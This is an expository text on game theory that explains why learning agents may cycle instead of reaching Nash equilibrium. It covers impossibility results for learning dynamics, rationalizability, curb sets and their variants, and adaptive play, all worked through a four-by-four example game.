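# Set-valued predictions of the joint behaviour of learning agents

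## Why predict a set of outcomes instead of one equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its usual prediction is a single point, the Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of behaviours from which no participant can gain by deviating alone. A set-valued prediction is weaker. It is a collection of outcomes that play enters and then does not leave, with no claim about which of them will occur in a given round. Theorists turned to such predictions largely because the behaviour of learning agents often circles or wanders without settling, as each agent's adjustments change the problem the others face.

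### Games, replies and equilibria

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every pure profile, which is a combination of one action per player. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's actions. A mixed profile assigns a mixed strategy to each player, and its payoffs are expected values.

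The two-player game below is small enough to solve by hand. Row and Column each choose an action from 1 to 4, and each cell shows Row's payoff and then Column's.

| Row \ Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **2** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **4** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is an action with the highest expected payoff given what the others play, or what the player believes they will play. A better reply is an action whose payoff is at least as high as that of the player's current action while the others' actions stay fixed, and it is strict if its payoff is higher. If Row plays action 2 against Column's action 1, Row's payoff is −1, and actions 1 and 3 are both strict better replies, but only action 1 is a best reply.

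In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. The equilibrium is strict if each player has no other best reply, so anyone who deviates alone does worse. The profile (4,4) is strict because a player who deviates alone lowers their payoff from 2 to −2.

No other pure profile is an equilibrium. For example, at (1,1) Column would rather play 2, and at (1,2) Row would rather play 2 as well. Two mixed equilibria remain. In the first, each player plays actions 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each. Each of these actions then has an expected payoff of (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, while action 4 would give −2. In the second, each player plays action 4 with probability q and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Actions 1 to 3 then each have an expected payoff of −2q, and action 4 has an expected payoff of 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2. These are equal at q = 1/3,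 so each of the other actions has probability 2/9 and each player's expected payoff is −2/3.

There are no other equilibria. When the opponent plays action 4, a player loses the same amount by playing 1, 2 or 3. The ranking of these three actions therefore depends only on how the opponent divides probability among those three, and the even division is the only equilibrium of the three-action game. The nine profiles in which both players use actions 1 to 3 form a block, which is a set containing every combination of actions from a given subset for each player.

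### Which equilibrium?

This game has three Nash equilibria, worth 2, 0 and −2/3 to each player, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which one to predict. The equilibrium (4,4) pays the most, but two players who have only ever faced actions 1 to 3 have no reason to try action 4, which pays −2 against each of those actions. This problem is general, because games without numerical coincidences in their payoffs always have an odd number of equilibria, often more than one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, see no principled and computationally feasible way to select one.

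Whether players eventually reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how they learn. Defenders of the equilibrium usually argue that players will reach it given enough time, whatever the theory leaves unresolved.

### Learning that does not settle

A learning rule maps an agent's experience so far to what it plays next. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. If Column has played action 1 in 60 of 100 rounds and action 2 in the other 40, Row expects a payoff of 0.6 from action 1, −0.2 from action 2, −0.4 from action 3 and −2 from action 4, so Row plays action 1.

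A trajectory is the path that play follows from a given start under given rules. If the players in the example take turns switching to their best replies, the trajectory from (1,1) runs through (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1), and then returns to (1,1).

A set of mixed profiles is an attractor if play never leaves it once inside, and play that starts nearby stays close and converges to it. If each player keeps shifting probability towards the current best reply, then (4,4) is an attractor. Once both players put more than three sevenths of their probability on action 4, action 4 is each player's only best reply, however they divide the rest, so its probability grows towards one.

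Lloyd Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that the frequencies in fictitious play can fail to converge to equilibrium when two players have just three actions each. Game theorists had once expected convergence in every game. Julia Robinson had proved it for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Koichi Miyasawa had proved it for two players with two actions each. The block of actions 1 to 3 is one of Shapley's games with the labels 2 and 3 swapped.

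Suppose the players have just played (1,1) for r rounds. In each round, Row earned 1 from action 1 and would have earned −1 from action 2, so action 1 leads action 2 by at least 2r in Row's running totals. Column then switches to 2. Row now earns 0 per round from action 1 and would earn 1 from action 2, so Row switches only after at least 2r rounds of (1,2). By the same argument, every later run lasts at least twice as long as the one before it, and run length grows at least 64-fold over each cycle of six runs. At the end of any run, the latest profile therefore accounts for more than half of all rounds played, so the frequencies cannot settle at one third. Action 4 is never chosen because its running total falls by 2 per round, while the totals of the other three actions sum to zero, so the best of them is never negative.

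Shapley's result concerns one learning rule, fictitious play. It holds for every choice of payoffs with the same ordering, however the players break ties, and, with small changes, when they move alternately. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, list several classes of games where fictitious play does converge, including zero-sum games, and identify some coordination games where it does not. Krishna and Sjöström, in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, found that in general the rule cannot converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions. Cycling also occurs under quite different rules, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*.

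People may come somewhat closer to equilibrium than learning theory predicts. In the experiments of *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of subjects repeatedly played one of two three-by-three games, each with a single mixed equilibrium. Theory predicted that learning would reach the equilibrium in one game and, given high enough payoffs, miss it in the other. Average play came close to equilibrium in both games, but the data showed strong cycles. In that laboratory, the equilibrium was therefore a decent forecast of long-run averages but a poor forecast of the next round.

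#### Rules that use only one's own payoffs

Shapley's example does not rule out a cleverer rule that converges in every game. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no rule in a large class, the uncoupled rules, does so. A rule is uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy may depend on everybody's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play is uncoupled, and so is any rule in which players look for good replies, because a player needs only their own payoffs to judge a reply. The result does not assume that the players are rational or even try to improve.

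One of the two proofs uses a game with three players and two actions each, in which player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. The only equilibrium has everyone randomising evenly. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 must play some probability y near one half in the new equilibrium to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two still randomise evenly. A rule that always converges must leave everyone's probabilities unchanged at this new equilibrium. But player 1's behaviour cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1's probability must also stay unchanged at that profile in the original game, for every y near one half. So if player 1 alone moves slightly away from equilibrium in the original game, the rule does not move player 1 back, and the same holds for the other two players. The matrix of the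 linear approximation around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to zero, so they cannot all have the negative real parts that stability requires.

The theorem shows that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game of a family if each game in the family has a single equilibrium and the family includes all the near neighbours of the game just described. A "rule" here is a smooth, deterministic differential equation that does not change over time and whose only memory is the current mixed profile, and convergence must include strict stability in the linear approximation. Some uncoupled rules do converge to equilibrium in special families, such as two-player zero-sum games. Others converge in every game to correlated equilibria, a looser notion that lets the players' choices depend on a common signal. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash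 equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies uncoupled rules that involve chance, one of which reaches approximate equilibria.

#### Rules that may use everything

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on information, so their players may know the whole game. They require only that the rule be continuous and deterministic and that it not move away from a Nash equilibrium. Convergence in their sense requires a function on the mixed profiles that keeps decreasing as long as play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected piece of the set of equilibria. They give a three-by-three game in which no such rule converges in this sense, in continuous or discrete time.

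The reason is topological. The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, while the space of all mixed profiles is a solid body without a hole. A convergent rule would have to shrink the whole body continuously into ever thinner tubes around the loop, which is impossible because the tubes have a hole through the middle.

This result is narrower than its title suggests. The game is degenerate, which almost no games are. In a two-player game, degeneracy means that some mixed strategy has more best replies than the number of actions it uses. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. The four-by-four example is nondegenerate, and moving towards (4,4) from any starting point converges in it. The result doesn't rule out random rules either, since players who keep jumping to a random profile will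 eventually land near an equilibrium, though only after an exponentially long time.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone, does not always help. For some of these amounts, there is a set of games with positive volume where no rule converges to the approximate equilibria. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the theorem, puts the limit of its method at about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But this result places a stricter requirement on the rule than the result for exact equilibria does, because every approximate equilibrium has to be a resting point.

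### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Players who head straight for the equilibrium are hardly learning, since they would have to know where it is before taking the first step. Finding a mixed equilibrium is also hard, even for two players, as Biggar and colleagues recall. The problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and a method that solved every case in a reasonable time would imply P = PPAD, which few computer scientists expect. This difficulty concerns the worst case. The four-by-four game can be solved by hand, but a forecaster with two players and a thousand actions each may be unable to compute the equilibrium.

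Hardness also limits how players could reach equilibrium. If some easily computed rule got there within a modest number of steps in every game, running it would be the fast method that nobody has found. Hardness does not exclude a rule whose steps are easy to compute but which takes exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even a rule like this cannot converge in every game unless P = PPAD. They proved hardness for two families of convergent rules, including rules that head straight for an equilibrium. The general conjecture is open, and they give reasons to think that the usual style of proof will not settle it.

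### What a set-valued prediction claims

An equilibrium can still be the right prediction when play converges to a single point. Under many common learning rules, that point must be a Nash equilibrium if every action had positive probability at the start. For cases where play does not converge to a point, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, ask what natural learning rules converge to instead, and the answer is generally a set.

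The example has two natural candidate sets, the profile (4,4) on its own and the nine-profile block. The claim about the block is that play starting nearby enters it and stays. For fictitious play, the arithmetic above proves that play stays in the block, since players who start on actions 1 to 3 never play action 4. This is useful because it rules out every profile in which exactly one player plays action 4, and with them the payoff of −2.

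An observer cannot use the claim to predict which of the nine profiles will come next, how long the current one will last, or in what order the others will follow. If play starts outside both sets, the observer also cannot predict which set it will end up in, or when. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) describes a more ambitious goal, a function that turns a distribution over starting points into a distribution over final outcomes. A set-valued prediction lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. The list can also be too long to be useful, as with the set of all sixteen profiles, which play never leaves whatever rule the agents follow.

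Theorems of this kind also differ in whether they concern the players' actual actions, the average of past play, or the players' mixed strategies. "Stays in the set" means something different in each case, and a result about averages does not by itself confine the next action.

Nearly all of them, like the impossibility results, rest on two assumptions. The first is that the game stays fixed, with the same players, actions and payoffs throughout. If the payoff at (4,4) fell from 2 to −3, the profile would immediately stop being an equilibrium, however stable it had been. The second is that each agent's learning rule is stationary, meaning that it stays the same function of experience. A stationary rule may still have a long memory or adapt more slowly over time. Fictitious play, for example, gives each new round less weight as the history grows, but it always uses the same function to turn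 the history into an action.

Both assumptions are easy to miss because they are built into the mathematics. Milionis and colleagues write φ(t, x) for the point that play reaches from x after a time t, and require that φ(t + t′, x) = φ(t′, φ(t, x)). This means that where play goes next depends on where it is now, not on the time. If an operator changes the payoffs halfway through, or swaps one agent's model for another, the equation no longer holds.

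## Sets closed under best replies

If every player chooses a best reply to some belief about the others, there may be actions that no player ever chooses, whatever those beliefs are. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently developed this observation into a set-valued prediction called rationalizability.

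Bernheim assumes that each player assigns probabilities to the others' choices and maximises expected payoff given those probabilities. He also assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nash equilibrium additionally requires these beliefs to be correct. Bernheim found this requirement plausible in some situations, such as when players have talked beforehand and agreed on an equilibrium, but he argued that rationality alone does not imply it.

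### Rationalizability

In a finite game, the rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated rounds of removal. Each round removes, for all players at once, every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. The process stops when a round removes nothing. At least one action survives for each player, because every belief has a best reply.

Suppose Row's payoff at (4,4) in the four-by-four game were −3 instead of 2, with all other payoffs unchanged. Row's action 4 would then pay −2 against Column's actions 1 to 3 and −3 against action 4. Randomising evenly over actions 1 to 3 would pay more in both cases, 0 and −2 respectively. The first round would therefore remove Row's action 4, because it could not be a best reply to anything. Column's action 4 would survive that round as the best reply to Row's action 4. The second round would remove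 it because it pays −2 against each of Row's remaining actions. The nine profiles on actions 1 to 3 would remain.

With the original payoffs, the process removes no actions. Row's best reply to each of Column's actions is the action with the same number, and Column's best replies to Row's actions 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 3, 1 and 4 respectively. Every action is therefore a best reply to some belief, so all 16 profiles are rationalizable and the prediction is uninformative.

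Playing a rationalizable action outside the equilibrium need not be a mistake. Bernheim gives a game with four actions per player and a single equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is 3. The first and third actions of both players are also rationalizable, because these four actions form a cycle in which each is a best reply to another. If the players used only these actions and were equally good at outguessing each other, each would get an average payoff of 3.5.

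Bernheim did not intend this as a theory of learning. In his view, players who know that a game will repeat are playing a new, larger game, so repetition gives rational players no way to reach equilibrium. He also examined cruder players, who choose a best reply to whatever the others did in the previous round. By round k, each action is a best reply to a best reply and so on, k levels deep. In a finite game, only rationalizable actions meet this condition once k is large enough, so from then on these players choose only rationalizable actions.

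### Curb sets

The rationalizable actions form the largest block that equals the set of its own best replies. Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, studied all such blocks, especially the smallest.

For a block X, let β(X) be the block that gives each player every action that is a best reply to at least one belief over X. A belief over X puts all its probability on the others' actions in X. Basu and Weibull then define three properties:

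- X is a curb set if β(X) ⊆ X, so that it contains all its best replies.
- A curb set X is tight if β(X) = X, so that it also contains nothing else.
- A curb set is minimal if no smaller curb set lies inside it.

If every player believes the others will stay inside a curb set, no player who chooses best replies will leave it. The set of all profiles is always a curb set, so a curb set narrows the prediction only if it is smaller than that.

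A three-by-three game from Asheim, Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets*, shows how the three properties differ.

| Row \ Column | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |

The block with Middle and Down for Row and Left and Right for Column is curb. Row's only best reply to any mixture of Left and Right is Down, and Column's best reply to any mixture of Middle and Down is Left or Right, never Centre. The block is not tight, because Middle is never a best reply inside it. Without Middle, Left is no longer a best reply either, so only (Down, Right) remains, which is tight and minimal.

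Every finite game has a minimal curb set. The set of all profiles is curb, and any curb set that is not minimal contains a smaller one. A finite game has finitely many blocks, so moving to smaller curb sets must eventually reach a minimal one. Basu and Weibull prove the same for infinite games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs by taking the intersection of a nested family of curb sets.

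A minimal curb set is always tight. If a player's action in the block were not a best reply to any belief over the block, deleting it would leave a smaller block that is still curb, because restricting beliefs to the smaller block cannot add best replies. The original block would then not be minimal.

Each curb set also contains the support of a Nash equilibrium, that is, all the actions that the equilibrium uses with positive probability. If players can use only actions in the curb set, the restricted game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. No action outside the set can do better against this equilibrium, because the set contains every best reply to beliefs over it. The equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game.

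A single profile is a curb set exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player's action is the only best reply to the others' actions. Basu and Weibull therefore describe minimal curb sets as the nearest set-valued generalisation of strict equilibria. Many games have no strict equilibrium, but a minimal curb set always exists.

The four-by-four game has exactly three curb sets: the strict equilibrium (4,4), the nine-profile block in which both players use actions 1 to 3, and the whole game, which is also the rationalizable set. The first two are minimal. Any curb set that contains Row's action 1 must contain Column's best reply 2, then Row's reply 2, Column's reply 3, Row's reply 3 and Column's reply 1. Starting from any other action below 4 leads through the same cycle, so a curb set that contains any such action contains the whole block. The block is closed under best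 replies, and fictitious play never leaves it, because against any belief over actions 1 to 3, the best of these actions has an expected payoff of at least 0, while action 4 gives −2. A curb set that contains both action 4 and an action below 4 must contain every action.

### Finding the sets

*Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (Benisch, Davis and Sandholm, 2010) gives a method for growing a curb set from a single action in two-player games.

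1. Choose one action of one player as the seed.
2. For the other player, add every action that is a best reply to some belief over the current block.
3. Do the same for the first player, keeping all earlier actions.
4. Repeat until neither player gains an action.

Steps 2 and 3 must cover all mixtures of the opponent's actions, of which there are infinitely many. A linear program handles them at once. To test Row's action a, the program looks for probabilities p(c) on Column's current actions c that are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy

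Σ p(c) u(a, c) ≥ Σ p(c) u(a′, c) for every other action a′ of Row,

where u is Row's payoff. If such probabilities exist, a is a best reply to that belief and joins the block. Otherwise no belief over the current block supports it.

Checking replies to single actions would not be enough. In the three-by-three game, Up is not a best reply to Left, Centre or Right. But if Column plays Left with probability p and Centre otherwise, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2p for Up, 2 − 2p for Middle and 5p for Down, so Up is a best reply for p between 1/4 and 1/3.

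In the four-by-four game, a start from Row's action 1 runs as follows.

| Step | Row's actions | Column's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | none |
| Column replies | 1 | 2 |
| Row replies | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Column replies | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Row replies | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Column replies | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

After that, nothing joins. A start from action 4 adds the other player's action 4 and stops.

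The method returns the smallest curb set that contains the seed, because it adds only actions that closure requires. This set may not be minimal. In the three-by-three game, starting from Up produces all nine profiles, although (Down, Right) is a curb set on its own. Finding every minimal set therefore requires trying each seed and discarding any result that contains a smaller one. Two minimal curb sets never share an action. If they did, both would contain the opponent's best replies to that action, and their overlap would be a smaller curb set.

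Let n be the total number of actions of both players. Growing a set from one seed takes at most on the order of n² linear programs, since each round tests up to n actions and at most n actions can join. Finding all minimal curb sets takes on the order of n³. A variant that grows all the seeds side by side, always extending the smallest candidate, finds a smallest curb set with on the order of n* · n² linear programs, where n* is the number of actions in that set. Each linear program can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole computation also takes polynomial time. However, for two players with a thousand actions each, the n³ bound is about eight billion linear programs.

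This polynomial bound contrasts with the hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium. Every curb set contains an equilibrium, so a search for one can start by shrinking the game to its smallest curb set. Any more-than-polynomial growth in running time then depends only on the size of that set. The reduction can be large even where rationalizability removes nothing, but it can also leave many actions that no equilibrium in the set uses. Benisch and colleagues construct minimal curb sets of any size whose only equilibrium uses two actions per player.

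In theory, Benisch and colleagues' search for a smallest curb set is faster than the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for finding an equilibrium that takes exponential time in the worst case. But when they measured running times, their search was slower on average by about two orders of magnitude. Klimm and Weibull (2009) report that their algorithm for finding all minimal sets ran considerably faster on two-player games than the one in *Algorithms for Rationalizability and CURB Sets* (Benisch, Davis and Sandholm, 2006). Benisch and colleagues agree that a later version of Klimm and Weibull's algorithm appears to scale better, but they knew of no direct comparison with Lemke–Howson.

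Their experiments also recorded the size of the sets, using games from GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games of types common in the academic literature. In most games, the smallest curb set was either a single pure equilibrium or the entire game. Most games with random payoffs had a very small one, but almost none did when the two players' payoffs were negatively correlated, with a covariance setting of −0.5. These counts come from artificial games with 20 or 40 actions in total, so they are weak evidence about any particular application. They do suggest that a forecaster should compute the smallest curb set before relying on the concept, since it may rule nothing out.

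### Beliefs about several opponents

With three or more players, the definition does not specify whether a player's belief may treat the others' choices as correlated. Allowing correlation can change which actions are best replies.

Suppose players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails, and player 3 chooses one of three bets. Heads pays 3 if player 1 shows heads, Tails pays 3 if player 1 shows tails, and Match pays 2 if players 1 and 2 show the same side. A losing bet pays 0. If player 3 expects two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2, then Match is the only best reply, because it pays 2 and each of the other bets pays 1.5 on average.

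Match is never a best reply to a belief that treats the two choices as independent. Let m be the probability of player 1's more likely side. Whatever player 2 does, the chance of a match is at most m, so the expected payoff from Match is at most 2m. The expected payoff from betting on player 1's more likely side is 3m.

Bernheim ruled out correlated beliefs because separate players' choices are independent events. He argued that any communication between players belongs in the description of the game. Basu and Weibull also use independent beliefs. But a player can hold correlated beliefs about independent choices. For example, player 3 may know that players 1 and 2 have picked up the same habit without knowing which one. A learner that records the others' joint actions may also find that they are correlated, and a prediction that assumes independence would then miss some of the learner's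 best replies.

Asheim and colleagues therefore allow correlated beliefs, and Klimm and Weibull call the resulting blocks sCURB, for strongly closed under rational behaviour. These blocks must contain the best replies to more beliefs, so every sCURB set is also a curb set under independent beliefs, but the converse does not hold. Under correlated beliefs, an action is never a best reply exactly when some other pure or mixed strategy gives a strictly higher payoff whatever the others do. With more than two players, Bernheim's version of rationalizability can remove further actions.

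The choice between independent and correlated beliefs also affects computation. For independent beliefs, the test multiplies the probabilities of different opponents' actions, so its constraints are quadratic with three players and of higher degree with more. Benisch and colleagues name this as the only obstacle to extending their algorithms. For correlated beliefs, the unknowns are the probabilities of the opponents' joint actions, so the test stays linear and Klimm and Weibull's algorithm can find all minimal sCURB sets in any finite game.

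### Equilibria that minimal curb sets leave out

*Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* recounts two opposing criticisms of Nash equilibrium. Some critics hold that some equilibria are implausible ways to play, while others, including Bernheim and Pearce, hold that equilibrium excludes behaviour consistent with rationality. Minimal curb sets differ from equilibrium in both respects, since they include profiles that are not equilibria and leave out some that are.

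The omissions are open to objection, because some of the missing equilibria pass demanding tests such as perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive when players make mistakes with some small probability. In the four-by-four game, the mixed equilibrium that includes action 4 is perfect because it uses every action, as any such equilibrium is. It fits inside no minimal curb set for the same reason.

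In one equilibrium of the three-by-three game, Row plays Up with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3, and Column plays Left with probability 1/4 and Centre with probability 3/4. This equilibrium is perfect and also proper, a stricter condition under which players make worse mistakes much less often. The game's only minimal curb set is (Down, Right), which contains none of the actions played in this equilibrium.

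Asheim and colleagues reply that such an equilibrium requires more precise beliefs than rationality can determine. Column is indifferent between Left and Centre if Row plays as the equilibrium prescribes, so Column's payoffs give no reason to choose Left exactly a quarter of the time. If Row suspects that the probability p of Left is above 1/3, Down becomes the best reply, because 5p exceeds 1 + 2p. If Column expects Row to reason this way, Column chooses Right. The mixed equilibrium of the four-by-four game is fragile in the same way. When a player expects action 4 with probability q and the other actions in equal shares, the player's own action 4 has an expected payoff 6q − 2 higher than the alternatives, and this difference changes sign at the equilibrium value of 1/3.

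This argument is convincing for players who form beliefs and then choose best replies to them. It is weaker where the frequencies of play converge, as Robinson proved they do under fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games. There the equilibrium describes average play well and a curb set still describes which actions can occur, so both predictions can be right.

Basu and Weibull regard minimal curb sets as benchmarks, because a more precise prediction can exclude plausible outcomes. In their example, a game has two strict equilibria, each player prefers a different one, and both earn nothing if they fail to coordinate. Each strict equilibrium is a minimal curb set, but if the players cannot agree on either, the plausible prediction is the larger curb set that contains both. A forecaster who doesn't know where play begins in the four-by-four game faces the same difficulty, and the smallest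 curb set that covers both possibilities is the whole game.

### Weaker closure conditions

Several variants change which best replies a block must contain. The differences show up when players are indifferent, as in two small games from Basu and Weibull. In one, Row has three actions.

| Row \ Column | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

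The profile (Middle, Right) is a perfect equilibrium, but it is fragile because Column is indifferent between Left and Right against Middle. If Column thinks Row is slightly more likely to stray to Top than to Bottom, Left is strictly better for Column. If Row then expects Left with probability above 1/3, Row prefers Top, and play moves to the strict equilibrium (Top, Left).

In the other game, Row has two actions. Top always gives Row a payoff of 1, while Bottom gives 1 against Left and 0 against Right. Column gets 1 at (Top, Left) and 0 everywhere else. A curb set containing (Top, Left) must also contain Bottom, because Row is indifferent against Left, and then Right, because Column is indifferent against Bottom. The only curb set is therefore the whole game, even though Row has no reason to choose Bottom, which never gives a higher payoff than Top and sometimes gives a lower one.

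Basu and Weibull handle the two-row game by requiring players to be cautious. Their curb* sets need only contain best replies that are not weakly dominated, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. This excludes Bottom, so (Top, Left) forms a curb* set by itself.

In 2004, Mark Voorneveld proposed prep sets, which contain at least one best reply to each belief over the block, though a player may have equally good actions outside it. Persistent retracts, which Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet introduced in 1984, are the smallest blocks that contain at least one best reply to every belief over the block and to every belief close enough to one of these. A player who slightly doubts that the others will stay inside the block therefore still has a best reply in it. Asheim and colleagues point out that persistence can depend on details of a game that seem strategically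 unimportant.

| Kind of set | Best replies the block must contain | Is (Middle, Right) such a set in the three-row game? | Is (Top, Left) such a set in the two-row game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curb | All, for beliefs over the block | No | No |
| Curb* | All that no strategy weakly dominates, for beliefs over the block | No | Yes |
| Prep | At least one, for beliefs over the block | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent retract | At least one, for beliefs over or near the block | No | Yes |

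Voorneveld proved in 2005 that minimal curb sets, minimal prep sets and persistent retracts coincide in generic games. They also coincide in the four-by-four game, where each action has a single best reply. For learning agents, the choice between them matters mainly when several actions earn exactly the same payoff. Play can then be expected to stay inside a curb set however the agents break ties, but inside a prep set only if they break ties in its favour.

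### How much doubt a set can withstand

A curb set contains every best reply of players who are certain that the others will play inside it. Olivier Tercieux weakened this assumption of certainty in 2006 with p-best-response sets. A block is a p-best-response set if it contains every best reply to every belief that puts probability at least p on the others' actions in the block. At p = 1 this is the curb condition, and lower values of p make the condition stricter because more beliefs count. Tercieux used the sets to study which equilibria of two-player games persist under small changes in payoffs.

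For (4,4), suppose a player expects action 4 with probability p and something else otherwise. The player's own action 4 then pays

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

Actions 1 to 3 each pay −2 when the opponent plays 4 and at most 1 otherwise, so none of them pays more than

−2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p.

One of them reaches this limit if all the opponent's remaining probability falls on the action it does best against. Action 4 is therefore the only best reply to every such belief exactly when 4p − 2 > 1 − 3p, or p > 3/7.

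For the nine-profile block, let p be the probability that the opponent plays one of actions 1 to 3. The player's own action 4 pays

−2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p.

The average payoff of the player's actions 1 to 3 is 0 when the opponent stays in the block and −2 when the opponent plays 4. The best of the three therefore has an expected payoff of at least −2(1 − p) = 2p − 2, with equality when the opponent divides probability evenly over actions 1 to 3. Action 4 has an expected payoff of 2 − 4p, so it is never a best reply exactly when 2p − 2 > 2 − 4p, which means p > 2/3.

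At p = 2/3 with an even division, all four actions have the same expected payoff, and each player holds this belief in the mixed equilibrium that uses all four. The inequalities are strict because at both thresholds an action outside the set ties with the best action inside it.

The strict equilibrium thus withstands any doubt below 4/7, and the block any doubt below 1/3. For p above 3/7 and up to 2/3, (4,4) is the only p-best-response set smaller than the whole game. A theorist who wants a single prediction could choose (4,4) on this basis. The calculation doesn't show that learning is more likely to end there, because it doesn't account for players' initial beliefs.

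### Beliefs that justify staying

The p-best-response condition concerns beliefs about actions. Asheim and colleagues ask where such beliefs could come from if players also reason about one another. They describe each player by a type, which is a belief about the others' actions and types. Their model includes every possible type.

A block X is epistemically robust in their sense if, for every p from some value below 1 up to 1, there is a collection of types Y that meets two conditions:

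- X consists of exactly the actions that are best replies for types in Y.
- Y includes every type that gives probability at least p to the others having types in Y and playing best replies.

Under the second condition, which matters most, no player may rely on the others having one particular type, or on their choosing one particular action when they have several best replies. Each player may also assign a small probability to the others being irrational or having types outside Y.

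The nine-profile block meets the definition for every p above 2/3. Let Y contain every type whose best replies are all among actions 1 to 3. A type that gives probability p to the opponent being in Y and playing a best reply must expect the opponent to play one of these actions with probability at least p. Its best replies are then all among the same three actions, by the calculation above, so it belongs to Y. Each of the three actions is a best reply for some type in Y, which satisfies the first condition. The same argument works for (4,4) with p above 3/7.

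In any finite game, every epistemically robust block is a curb set, and every curb set contains an epistemically robust block, so the smallest blocks of the two kinds are identical. This equivalence holds because, whatever a player believes about play within a finite curb set, any action outside it is worse than the best action inside by at least some fixed amount, and a small enough doubt can't make the outside action a best reply.

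The result gives a reason to exclude everything outside a minimal curb set without assuming common knowledge of rationality. Each player needs only to be confident enough that the others are rational and have the relevant types. However, robustness doesn't explain how players come to hold such beliefs, and a block's failure to be robust doesn't prove that players will avoid its actions. Asheim and colleagues also have in mind reasoning players who meet only once.

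For learning agents, a record of past play can replace reasoning about types. In fictitious play, each player's belief is the frequency of the opponent's past actions, so if all play so far lies in a curb set, all later play does too. The thresholds extend this to records that include some play outside the set. If action 4 makes up less than a third of each player's past choices in the four-by-four game, neither player chooses it again, and its share keeps falling. If it makes up more than three sevenths of each player's past choices, both choose it in every later round. Some learners base their beliefs only on recent play, and several such processes eventually settle in a minimal curb set.

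## Best-reply learners with finite memory

Fictitious play uses every past round, so early accidents can influence beliefs for a very long time. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies learners who forget older rounds. In each round, individuals are drawn at random from a large population, one for each role, and each chooses a best reply to a sample of recent play. In this process, known as adaptive play, each player sees k rounds drawn without replacement from the last m (summarised in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, Bokrantz, 2010).

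### The process as a Markov chain

The state of the process is the record of the last m rounds. In the four-by-four game with m = 18 there are 16¹⁸ such records, about 5 × 10²¹. After each round the oldest profile drops out and the new one joins, so each state has at most 16 successors. Their probabilities depend only on the current state, which makes the process a Markov chain.

Suppose k = 9 and Column's last 18 actions were twelve 4s and six 1s. If Row's sample contains all six 1s, Row expects 0 from action 1 and −2/3 from action 4, so it plays 1. After any other sample, Row plays 4. If all samples are equally likely, Row draws all six 1s in 220 of 48,620 cases, or about 0.5%.

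A recurrent class is a group of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves once it enters. Every finite chain eventually enters one with probability one. These classes depend only on which moves have positive probability.

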